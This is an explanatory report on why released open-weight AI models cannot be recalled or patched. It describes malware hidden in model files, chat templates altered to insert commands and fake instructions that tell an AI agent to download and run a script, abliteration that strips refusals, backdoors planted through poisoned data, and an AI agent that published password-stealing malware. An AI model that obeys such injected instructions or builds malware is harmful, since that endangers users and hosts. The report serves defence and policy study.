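A third of the files with a verdict were labeled "caution", too many for the label to be much use to users. Even the "unsafe" label was unreliable, because the researchers classified all 21 of those files as harmless. PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, looks mainly at which functions a file mentions. Legitimate models sometimes need the same functions as malicious ones, so PickleScan raised false alarms on 177 of 706 harmless files. Those 706 were the "unsafe" files and files without a result, so the rate for ordinary files may be lower.

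Scanners also miss some malicious files. Some scanners don't unpack a file the same way as the program that will load it, so an attacker can hide the malicious part where only the loading program will read it. Qin and colleagues built a scanner that follows a file's instructions step by step without carrying out the dangerous ones. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. However, they designed the test themselves, and an attacker can study a published scanner before writing a new malicious file.

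Another defence is a safer loading program that runs only functions from an approved list. In an earlier test, one such program, PickleBall, failed to open a fifth of the harmless models. A user whose model won't load may well turn the protection off.

Attackers have also exploited formats that contain no pickle instructions. People who run language models at home mostly use GGUF files, each of which includes a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a November 2026 scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site, which found five malicious GGUF models with a total of 2,428 downloads. Calling these downloads "victims" is an exaggeration, since one person can download a file several times and never run the hidden code.

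An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of the five. It hid a program for controlling Windows computers at the end of each file, after the model's weights, in a section that programs don't read when they load the model. At first the hidden program did nothing. Mir2k later changed the chat templates so that every answer began with a command and a request that the user run it. The command extracted and started the hidden program. A scan at upload would have found a harmless template, so hosts also need to check files when their owners change them.

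An attacker can't use this hiding place in a Safetensors file, because the loading program rejects any file with extra data at the end. But Safetensors models also have chat templates, stored in a separate file, where an attacker can still add secret instructions. In the other malicious GGUF models, when the user typed a certain phrase, the template inserted a fake instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script.

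All five models were online when Düzgün published the findings. The next day, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had disabled them, but one copy was still available on Ollama, another source of models for home use.

A model's repository can also contain ordinary Python code, which runs if the user has told the loading program to trust it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog caught an AI agent using this method in November. The agent published a fake Llama model that stole passwords, tested it on its own machine, and so posted its own passwords to Hugging Face. Five hours later the same account tried again with a model that contained only code and no numbers, and the site displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories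 that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims. PyPI acts about as quickly, also because nobody argues for keeping a file once it has been shown to steal passwords.

### Models for cyberattacks

Hosts have done much less about models that are dangerous because of what they can do. In the clearest reported case, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, in early October 2026. The uploader, Audnai, had included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name. Abliteration alters a model so that it stops refusing requests.

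Stokel-Walker asked the company why it had removed this model and not others, and got no answer. Audnai still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site, which users had to accept conditions to access, and claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another uploader described their version as "built for offensive cybersecurity". In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". The company left up a very similar model with a more discreet name, so the removal looks like a reaction to one unusually frank name and doesn't amount to a limit on how capable a model may be.

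Removing all the abliterated copies might not have made much difference in this case. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple tricks got past the original model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models and keeps its own weights private, but others can easily check the result because anyone can download GLM-5.3. If it holds up, the model most worth restricting was the original that Zhipu AI published. Someone who wanted an altered copy could also make one with Heretic, the free program for removing refusals.

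Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could do this, but told Stokel-Walker that offering finished models to everyone was different. The deepfake models suggest he has a point, because many people who would never train a model will download one. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, replied that removing refusals only turns a model into "an answering machine".

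Defenders have their own reasons for wanting such models. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face. Boudier (2026) says in *Be Ready Before the Attack* that the company first tried and failed to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, and urges security teams to set up an open model before they need it. A model that refuses to read real attack commands is of little use to a security team that has to show it thousands of them.

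## Why can a released model not be recalled or patched like a package?

Hugging Face can delete a model from its own site, but anyone who has already downloaded the model still has it. Packages are no easier to recall, as the copies on PyPI's mirrors showed. But when software has a flaw, its developers can publish a fix that protects every server that installs it. A fix can't offer the same protection against a model that helps people break into servers, because attackers run the model on their own computers and have no reason to install the fix.

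*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which people used through its servers. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August. People were soon downloading it from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

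### The argument from open source

Many supporters of open models reply that nobody can recall Linux either, and that this has not harmed it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, went further in a statement accompanying one of the Llama releases, arguing from the history of open-source software that open models would be safer than closed ones.

*Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) partly supports this argument. Anyone can test an open model for weaknesses and publish the results, and other developers can learn from them. With a closed model, outsiders mostly have to take the company's word.

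The history of open-source software gives the argument some support. Andres Freund could trace a slow login to the xz backdoor although he had nothing to do with xz. Outside researchers showed that attackers could exploit PHP's memory limit problem, and PHP's developers fixed it. CISA adds that most security specialists think openly shared attack tools help defenders more than attackers, who would often get hold of such tools anyway. (Kenna Security's figures on early exploits point the other way.)

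Keeping a model closed may not delay the spread of its capabilities for long either. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, puts the best open models only a few months behind the best closed ones.

But openness makes software safer only when people can read the code, a fix removes the hazard, and users want the fix and can get it easily.

### Can anyone read the weights?

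A reviewer can read a line of source code, see that it sends passwords to a stranger, and remove it. Many projects also have reproducible builds, which let anyone recompile the published source and check that the result is identical to the program people download.

Nobody can review a model's weights like this, because the weights have no clear link to the model's behaviour that a reviewer could follow (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026, *Can Open Be Too Open?*). A few developers also publish their training data and methods, but this is of limited help because nobody can inspect that much data closely. A few poisoned documents are often enough to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off.

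An auditor can't simply repeat the training and compare the results, because the same method and data produce slightly different weights each time. Few could afford to try anyway. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models would cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices. Researchers have verified the training of models with about a billion weights, but the method is still too slow for the leading models.

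It is also hard to know whom to blame for a backdoor in a model. The history of xz linked the malicious changes to Jia Tan's account, but a model's developer can say that a stranger planted the malicious text on a website before the developer collected it for training, and this may well be true.

Having many reviewers still helps, because outsiders can find faults by running a model, but without the training data they can only guess at the causes. Nobel and colleagues give the example of a model that uses the word "delve" too often, perhaps because its training text included a lot of formal Nigerian English.

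### What would a fix have to do?

Software fixes are often imperfect. PHP's October fix was incomplete, and *P2Patch* (2026) lists other official fixes that left part of the original problem in place. The developers of AntiSamy, a library that cleans up untrusted web content, closed one such gap after 13 days but had already published two releases containing it. Some gaps in other projects were still open in August 2026, although attackers couldn't necessarily reach them. In each case, a programmer could still identify the remaining fault and write a change to remove it.

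Developers cannot repair a model as simply and reliably as they can patch a package. They can train it further to refuse certain requests or to forget a subject, but a research review by Zingg and colleagues found that neither method holds up well. A lasting repair would probably require training the model again.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can avoid some of this work by putting a separate filter around the model. Anthropic, for example, screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work. A developer can also supply a filter with a downloadable model, but anyone who runs the model can switch the filter off.

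People can also remove the safeguards inside the model. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make this tedious. Removing them is not very expensive at present. In 2024, Nobel and colleagues put the cost at less than $200 for a determined person. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts it at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, the Chinese open-weight model whose altered copies appeared on Hugging Face.

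Outsiders also can't contribute fixes to a model as they do to Linux. A programmer who finds a bug in Linux can send a patch, and a maintainer can read it to see what it changes. If someone sent Meta a list of altered weights, a reviewer couldn't work out their effect by reading them. A company that finds a serious flaw in an open model may therefore have to ask the original developer to fix it, just as it would with a closed one.

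### Who would install it?

Suppose 1,000 people download a model, and ten of them use it for fraud. The developer then publishes a safer version, and 900 of the 990 honest users switch to it. They may be better off, but all ten fraudsters can keep using the old version. Now suppose a flaw affects 1,000 web servers and 900 of their owners install the fix. An attacker has lost 90% of the targets and can't do anything about it.

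Browsers and phones install most security fixes automatically. Other software is updated less reliably, as the many servers running outdated versions of PHP show. Open-weight developers are in an even weaker position because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they can't guarantee that users will adopt an update.

Honest users may have good reasons to keep an old version. A company that has fine-tuned a model has to repeat the work to adopt a new version. Other users chose a downloadable model because nobody else could change it. Vonk recommends running models locally because no company can then withdraw them, raise the price or quietly alter them. If a developer could remotely disable a dangerous ability in every copy, it could also disable anything else, and these users would lose the independence they wanted.

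### When does publication help defenders?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue more generally, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, that publishing research can help people misuse a technology and can also help others protect against misuse. Which effect is larger depends partly on whether attackers would have discovered the same thing anyway and whether defenders can do anything useful with the information. Software is a favourable case for defenders because a patch takes little effort to make, usually removes the flaw completely, and can spread through automatic updates. They warn AI researchers against borrowing the conclusions of computer security without checking that the same is true of their own work.

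The argument is strongest for a browser flaw. Once the browser's developers know about the flaw, a small team can write one patch that protects hundreds of millions of people within days. Publishing the details afterwards does little harm and teaches other developers to avoid the mistake.

A model that finds browser flaws is harder to deal with. In a test that Vonk describes, an Anthropic researcher left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The browser's developers can fix those flaws, but attackers can use the model to look for others. Defenders can do the same, so the outcome depends largely on who acts on the results first. Maintainers already had thousands of AI-found flaws waiting for a fix in November 2026, which is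 a bad sign for defenders.

Persuasive fraud can't be fixed with a software patch. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss a case in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice to get money out of a company. A company can protect itself by requiring staff to call back on a known number before they pay, but every company has to adopt the rule separately, and its staff have to follow it even when they are busy. Publishing a program that detects fake voices might help, but criminals could test their fakes against it until some got through.

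Some defences against fraud can be deployed centrally. Kapoor and colleagues note that email filters can catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them. A few large email providers can therefore protect many people, much as a browser's developers can.

Dangerous biological knowledge looks like the worst of these cases. Scientists may need years to develop a vaccine, factories must then make it, and health workers must give it to people one at a time. A vaccine also protects against only one disease or a few related ones. If a lack of knowledge is holding an attacker back, publishing it could do harm long before anyone can use it for defence.

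It is less clear how often a lack of knowledge holds attackers back. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which access to a language model gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information for a biological attack. Models have since improved. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test of practical biological knowledge that OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The best models came within five percentage points of the company's estimate for human experts. The test doesn't settle the matter, because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it.

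### How much does one release add?

Kapoor and colleagues argue that people should judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what is already possible. If a model only repeats what is on Wikipedia, withholding it prevents little harm. To estimate marginal risk, they ask what the threat is, how bad it already is and what defences exist. They then look for evidence that open models make it worse, consider how easily new defences could offset the added risk, and state what remains uncertain.

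The threat of fake sexual images comes mostly from individuals and online groups who target public figures or people they know. Even without open image generators, they could use Photoshop and face-swapping programs, and a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 such images. Existing defences were weak, and open generators made the problem considerably worse because once someone had fine-tuned one on a particular woman, people with no skill could use it. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop the spread of the generators themselves, some of which can run on a phone, but that hosts could and should stop distributing the versions made for this purpose. They were mainly unsure how much of the abuse would move to small or encrypted services. The copies that appeared after Civitai's later ban suggest they were right to worry.

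They reached the opposite conclusion about finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use models too, and nobody had shown that criminals were successfully using open ones. That conclusion was reasonable in early 2024 but now needs another look. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release publicly. On another test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, while GLM-5.3's predecessor had scored zero.

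The answer also depends on what one compares the release with. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on the biology test. But open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, so gpt-oss-120b probably added little to what people could already download.

This is a fair way to judge one release, but it can mislead when developers apply it repeatedly. Once GLM-5.3 is public, the next model with similar hacking ability adds almost no marginal risk, and a slightly better one adds only a little. Every developer can honestly report a small addition while the total risk keeps growing. Nobody can reverse an open-weight release that turns out badly, as a company can with a closed model, so the comparison should probably include the models a developer expects to follow its own, as well as those already available.

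Kapoor and colleagues don't present marginal risk as a complete test for whether to release a model. It leaves out the benefits, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. Those unknown dangers are a stronger reason for caution when a release is irreversible than when a company can withdraw it.

### What would defenders and researchers lose?

Closing models would have drawbacks too. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that some organisations can't share their private code with an outside company, but can examine it with a model on their own computers. Such a model can sort through possible flaws or draft patches, although people still have to check its work. A cheap model that raises many false alarms may cost more overall. Hugging Face had a similar need after the break-in in July 2026.

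Researchers also need models that stay the same, because they can't repeat an experiment on a closed model that its owner has retired. Safeguards can prevent some legitimate studies, such as simulations of how people abuse one another online. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best then available. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models was preventing a few companies from holding too much power.

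These are good reasons to publish many models, but they don't make a release easier to reverse. Researchers and criminals can both rely on an open model because its developer can't take it away.

Better methods for reading models' internals might change some of this. Zingg and colleagues base their conclusions on present tools and expect that those conclusions may need revising. If a bank could reliably inspect a model's weights for backdoors, openness would protect the bank much as it protects users of Linux. Such inspection would do less to stop a criminal who already knows what the model can do and wants it for that reason. The same methods might also help people find and remove the model's safeguards.

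### Whom does the model harm?

CISA distinguishes between harms that the person running a model wants and harms that person would like to avoid. This distinction is more useful here than the general question of whether open models are safe, because software practice carries over well to the unwanted harms but badly to the wanted ones.

Suppose a hospital downloads a model that secretly gives bad advice when a certain phrase appears in a patient's notes. Because the hospital is the victim, it will cooperate with anyone who warns it. The site hosting the model can quarantine it and publish an advisory with the file's hash, so that other hospitals can check whether they have the same file. The hospital can delete the model and use another, so nobody has to repair the weights. A signature can help the hospital check who published the replacement.

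*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) explains why investigators would often need more than a model's weights. In its hypothetical example, a self-driving car hits a woman in a wheelchair at night. The training data might show that it included too few people in wheelchairs or too few dark streets. The car's records might show that it detected her but braked too late. In ordinary software, publishing the source code answers many such questions, but an AI system's behaviour also depends on its data, its instructions and the equipment around it. A developer can publish one of these and keep the others private. CISA would like developers to train models on public data, or in a way that outsiders can verify, so that more people can look for hidden faults.

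Suppose a gang downloads a model that writes convincing fraudulent emails. An advisory about this ability would only confirm that the model suits the gang's purpose. A signature would help the gang avoid fake copies, and the gang would ignore a safer version. Nobel and colleagues see no practical way to make such people stop using a model once its weights are public.

The remaining defences have to work without the user's cooperation. Developers can decide before release which abilities to include, and hosts can make a model harder for casual users to find. Most other protection has to come from people who may never have heard of the model, such as those who run email services and banks or develop software that attackers target. CISA therefore recommends different measures for different harms, including software built to resist common attacks and better support for victims of fake sexual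 images.

A developer might discover that its model has both problems: web pages can trick it into revealing a company's private files, and it is very good at breaking into other people's computers. If the developer published a new version that corrected both, the company would have good reason to install it, but an attacker who wanted help breaking into computers would keep using the old one.

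## What can be checked before a model is released, and reported afterwards?

Developers of an open-weight model have the most control over its dangerous abilities before anyone downloads it. They can leave hazardous material out of the training data, test what an attacker could do with the finished model, and give defenders early access. After release, they can do little except pass on information. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems with these measures.

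### Leaving hazardous material out

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict a huge amount of text. Developers usually add safeguards afterwards by training the model to refuse certain requests. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried removing text about potentially dangerous biology before pretraining, so that an attacker would find little of that knowledge to recover from the model.

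Their filter first checked each training document against a list of key terms, which another language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than 90% of the training documents contained few or none of these terms and passed without further checks. A small model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then classified the rest. The stricter version skipped this second stage and removed every document the list had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

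The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. They tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions, after fixing some of its flaws. Always picking the longest answer had scored 46%, compared with 25% expected from guessing. In a harder version, where the models couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower scores on unrelated subjects.

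The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to disrupt its processing of harmful subjects. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid it.

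Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attack of ten thousand steps costs about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to get than the computing, since the documents and test questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to prepare. But once someone has made such a collection, they can share it with others.

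Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained a model to get worse at medical text at intervals during pretraining. An attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as with filtering alone. Their largest reported gain was in a model with only a billion weights. Researchers also haven't settled why filtering works. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that missing knowledge may not fully explain the *Deep Ignorance* result, because the speed of relearning also depends on how the weights are arranged.

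A filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant scientific abstract before each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but every defence failed when the researchers both supplied the abstract and fine-tuned the model. Nobody seems to have measured how much worse a filtered model with a search tool does at complex real tasks than an unfiltered one. The researchers also tried training models on false biology documents, but this had no clear benefit and sometimes raised the models' scores.

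Filtering training data works better for keeping facts out of a model than for preventing unwanted behaviour. Models trained without toxic text have not been consistently harder to turn toxic. Filtering may also be a poor defence against hacking, because people need much the same knowledge to attack a program as to repair it. Casper and colleagues add that nobody knows whether larger models need stricter filters, how well filters work across many languages, or when a model can work out something dangerous from harmless text.

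### The viruses missing from Evo 2

Some developers already filter the training data for specialised biology models. Evo 2 is an open model that predicts and writes DNA sequences. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), its developers trained it on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi.

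*Evo 2*, an account of the model's first year by Arc Institute, which led the work, reports that the omission made the model worse at predicting human viruses. When testers tried to get the model to generate proteins from dangerous viruses, the results were "effectively random".

The institute's own research also shows how much fine-tuning can add to a model's abilities. After further training on thousands of genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, Evo 2 designed 285 new ones, of which 16 worked. Those viruses don't infect people, and the developers had not excluded them from the original training data, so the result doesn't prove that an attacker could fine-tune the model to design working viruses that do infect people.

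Maiwald and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could undo a filter like this. They trained protein models of several sizes, with and without viral proteins. Filtering hurt the larger models more on viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost ability, for no more than about $80 for the largest model. Scientists publish many viral sequences in open databases, so collecting the data is probably easier here than for *Deep Ignorance*.

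Filtering therefore seems worth doing, mainly because it takes few resources and stops people who would misuse the model without modifying it. It isn't enough to justify releasing a model that would be dangerous without the filter. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) sets out tests that compare Evo 2 before and after fine-tuning on viral sequences. The fine-tuned version is closer to what an attacker would have.

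### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train this one much further.

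They first rewarded the model for answering harmful requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory instructions with deliberate mistakes for it to find. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find hidden text. They blocked websites that gave away the solutions.

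OpenAI calls a model's biological ability "High" if it could meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. The researchers used o3 as a baseline, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below High. They also tested open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

| | Against o3 | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | Still below human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions |
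| Biology, tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser |
| Hacking | Equal or worse on every test | Failed every simulated network without hints |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded from these results that even the altered model did not reach "High" in biology or hacking. On most biology tests, at least one other open model already did as well as gpt-oss-120b, or nearly as well. OpenAI then released the original model and kept the altered one private.

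This was a much better test than counting how often a model refuses, because attackers can remove the refusals. But the researchers did not fine-tune the other companies' models, so they probably overstated how far ahead the altered gpt-oss was. The hacking exercises also included no unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI itself chose the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision.

The result also applies only to what attackers could do in 2025. People will still have the weights when fine-tuning methods and tools for AI agents improve, so a developer should leave a wide margin below any threshold.

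The study also showed that a weak filter may do nothing. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model without this reduction. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, had tried to remove the subject altogether.

There is no standard test for other developers to copy. People can alter a model by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights, compressing it or merging it with another model, and a safeguard that survives one change may fail after another. Casper and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know which combinations of changes they need to test. Researchers also lack an affordable way to test the thousands of altered models that other people upload.

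### Tiers of access

Developers can release a model to some people without releasing it to everyone. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of access that depend on how safe a developer can show the model to be. Most models would stay open to all. For a more dangerous model with clear scientific uses, researchers would need approval to download the weights, much as they do to get medical records from UK Biobank. Others could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights.

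They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier. A tier that lets people download the weights relies on every one of them to keep the files private. UK Biobank has the same problem with its data, but a leaked model could be useful to many more people. The sandbox is safer but may be too restrictive for researchers who need to study or change the weights.

The proposal depends on an agreed measure of danger, and none existed in mid-2025. Özcan and colleagues point out that Anthropic had flagged its closed model Opus 4 as a possible biological and chemical weapons risk, while DeepSeek openly released a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. General scores are a poor guide to weapons risk, but nobody had published comparable tests to show whether DeepSeek's model was safer.

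### Giving defenders a head start

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. Fortune (2026) reports that the programme, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google and Microsoft, along with about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use the model to check their own systems and open-source code.

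By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join. A week later the company split the next version into two models. Poireault's *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a public version with safeguards, while access to Mythos 5 remained restricted.

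Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, call this kind of delay an "embargo window". It resembles the embargo on the PHP flaws, which gave a small group time to prepare before attackers had the same information, and was useful only if people repaired something during it.

But PHP's developers had two known flaws to fix and had chosen a release date. Nobody can list in advance everything that Mythos will find, so it isn't obvious when the defenders will have finished. The linux-distros mailing list requires its members to publish after 14 days, while Anthropic decides for itself when to widen access and whom to admit.

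Trump and colleagues want developers to state which tested ability led them to restrict a model and what must happen before the restriction ends, and then to report publicly what changed. Otherwise a company could use safety as an excuse to protect its business. They also warn that biology would need a wider group than Glasswing, because the relevant experts work in hospitals, public health laboratories and companies that make DNA to order. A voluntary US scheme for cybersecurity gives the government at most a month of early access, which may be far too short for these experts.

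Early access also does little good if partners find flaws faster than they can be fixed. Only about 4% of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger had a recorded fix in November 2026. If that is typical, many of the flaws the partners found will still be unfixed when attackers get a similar model.

They may not have to wait long. By early October 2026, people were sharing altered copies of GLM-5.3, which had nearly matched Mythos Preview at building Chrome exploits. By that measure, defenders had a head start of at most about six months.

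### Could an open-weight developer do the same?

An open-weight developer could run a new model on its own servers for three months, give free access to people who maintain browsers and operating systems, and publish the weights on a date announced in advance. This would be closer to an embargo than Glasswing is, because it would have a fixed end date.

The end of the restricted period would also matter more for an open-weight model. Anthropic could follow its restricted model with a public one that had safeguards, and it could still withdraw access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that Mythos 5 was unavailable for a time and that the company restored it for some American organisations after the government approved. Once an open-weight developer publishes the weights, attackers can use the model on any flaw that defenders haven't fixed.

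Casper and colleagues suggest letting outsiders fine-tune a model on the company's servers before an open release. If many of them train it for fraud, the developer can see this and change its release plans. This works best if attackers don't expect to be watched, and the more patient ones would wait until the weights are released.

None of the ways to release only part of a model looks ready for a large one. A developer can give users most of the model and keep the rest on a server, but attackers may be able to reconstruct a small missing part, and sending data back and forth makes the model slow. Tying a model to secure hardware would exclude many users. Encryption methods that let people use a model without reading its weights can handle only tens of millions of weights, while gpt-oss-120b has thousands of times as many.

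The main obstacle is probably commercial. If a developer waits three months, a competitor may release a similar model first. The developer would then lose customers, and the defenders would have less time than they expected. A delay would therefore work better if several leading developers agreed to it.

### What open-weight developers report

Few developers said much about any of these measures in 2025. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of that year's most downloaded open language models, one per organisation, and noted which safeguards the reports mentioned.

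| Safeguard | Models whose reports mention it |
|---|---|
| Removing or selecting training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Ways to trace the model and its copies | 0 |

Alibaba's report on Qwen3 had one to three sentences about data. The reports on DeepSeek-R1 and on GLM-4.5, from Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), mentioned none of the five safeguards. Companies outside China left similar gaps. Google wrote as little about Gemma 3's data as Alibaba did about Qwen3's, and South Korea's LG mentioned none of the safeguards. Moonshot was not among the ten organisations.

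A developer may take precautions without writing about them. The count also leaves out measures also used with closed models, such as the separate models that Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have published to screen for harmful requests. The survey stops in October 2025, so it can't show whether developers became more careful as their models got better at hacking.

Özcan and colleagues found similar differences among Western companies. Meta had a safety framework but published no assessment of Llama 4 against it. OpenAI delayed its open model in 2025, citing safety. This is the clearest example in these accounts of a developer delaying an open release for that reason.

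Some of the missing tests have come from competitors. OpenAI compared the biological knowledge of three Chinese models with that of its own, and Anthropic's staff tested the safeguards on GLM-5.3. Such tests are useful, but they generally come after release, when the developer can no longer withhold the model.

Casper and colleagues think companies have little reason to invest in safeguards that a determined person can eventually remove. A company that publishes frank results from a worst-case test may also look more dangerous than one that publishes nothing. That disadvantage would remain unless customers, hosts or governments asked every developer for the same tests.

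### Who should hear about a flaw?

A person who finds a flaw in PHP can report it to PHP's security team, which can fix it. When the problem is in an AI model, someone other than the developer can often do more about it.

| Problem | Who most needs the report | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden phrase makes the model give bad advice | Host and the organisations using it | Disable the file, publish its hash, change to another model |
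| A simple trick gets past the refusals | Developer, and companies that offer the model to the public | Improve the next version, add a filter to the service |
| The model is good at finding browser flaws | Browser developers | Use it to find the flaws first and fix them |
| The model designs DNA that suppliers' safety checks miss | Companies that make DNA to order | Update their checks before filling more orders |

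Trump and colleagues give some support for the last case. They cite research in which AI protein-design tools strained DNA suppliers' checks, and early warning helped strengthen those checks.

The reporting system for software doesn't fit most of these problems well. A CVE number usually leads users to a fixed version of the program, and there is no established equivalent for a model's behaviour. A model may answer the same question safely nine times and dangerously the tenth, so people would have to agree how often a fault must occur before it counts. A fine-tuned copy may or may not have the same fault, and there may never be a corrected version.

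A shared number would still help a hospital find out whether anyone had reported a problem with its model. If a report describes an ability that criminals want, the details should probably go first to the people who can defend against it.

The delay before a report is published should depend on how long defenders need, even if the developer has nothing to fix. Project Zero's 90-day deadline gives a software maker time to write a fix. If a researcher finds a way to remove an open model's safeguards, the developer can't change the copies people already have, so waiting 90 days may achieve nothing. If the report is about the model's hacking ability, browser developers could use the 90 days to search their own code for flaws.

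Casper and colleagues cite work by their co-author Shayne Longpre and others on systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. They say many open developers take part in programmes that pay for such reports. But they add that some major developers don't consistently commit to taking no action against good-faith researchers, and a few make it legally or technically harder to test their safeguards. Anyone can test a downloaded model without asking, but a researcher may hesitate to publish the results if the licence seems to forbid the test.

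### Tracing a model's descendants

A report about one model may also apply to hundreds of others, because a hidden fault may survive when other people fine-tune the model. The host and the people using the fine-tuned versions would need to know which model those versions came from.

A developer can sign a model's files as maintainers sign software releases, but fine-tuning changes the weights, so the signature no longer matches. Each person who modifies the model would have to sign the new version and record which model it came from. Honest developers could do this fairly easily, but someone who had stripped the safeguards from a model would have good reason to leave the record blank.

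Researchers have tried to recover the missing information from the weights themselves. One method is to put a watermark in the original model, a hidden pattern that should still be recognisable in copies, but common changes such as compression and fine-tuning can make current watermarks undetectable. Another is to compare two models' weights and estimate whether one was made from the other. A single comparison takes little compute, but charting the models on a site as large as Hugging Face would take millions of them, and people upload new models every day. The methods also have trouble with models that combine several parents, and with distillation, which means training a new model on an old one's answers without copying any weights.

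A host that received a serious report could start by comparing just the flagged model with the most downloaded models of a similar design, then warn the owners of any close matches. Some matches would be wrong, so a warning would be a safer first step than removal.

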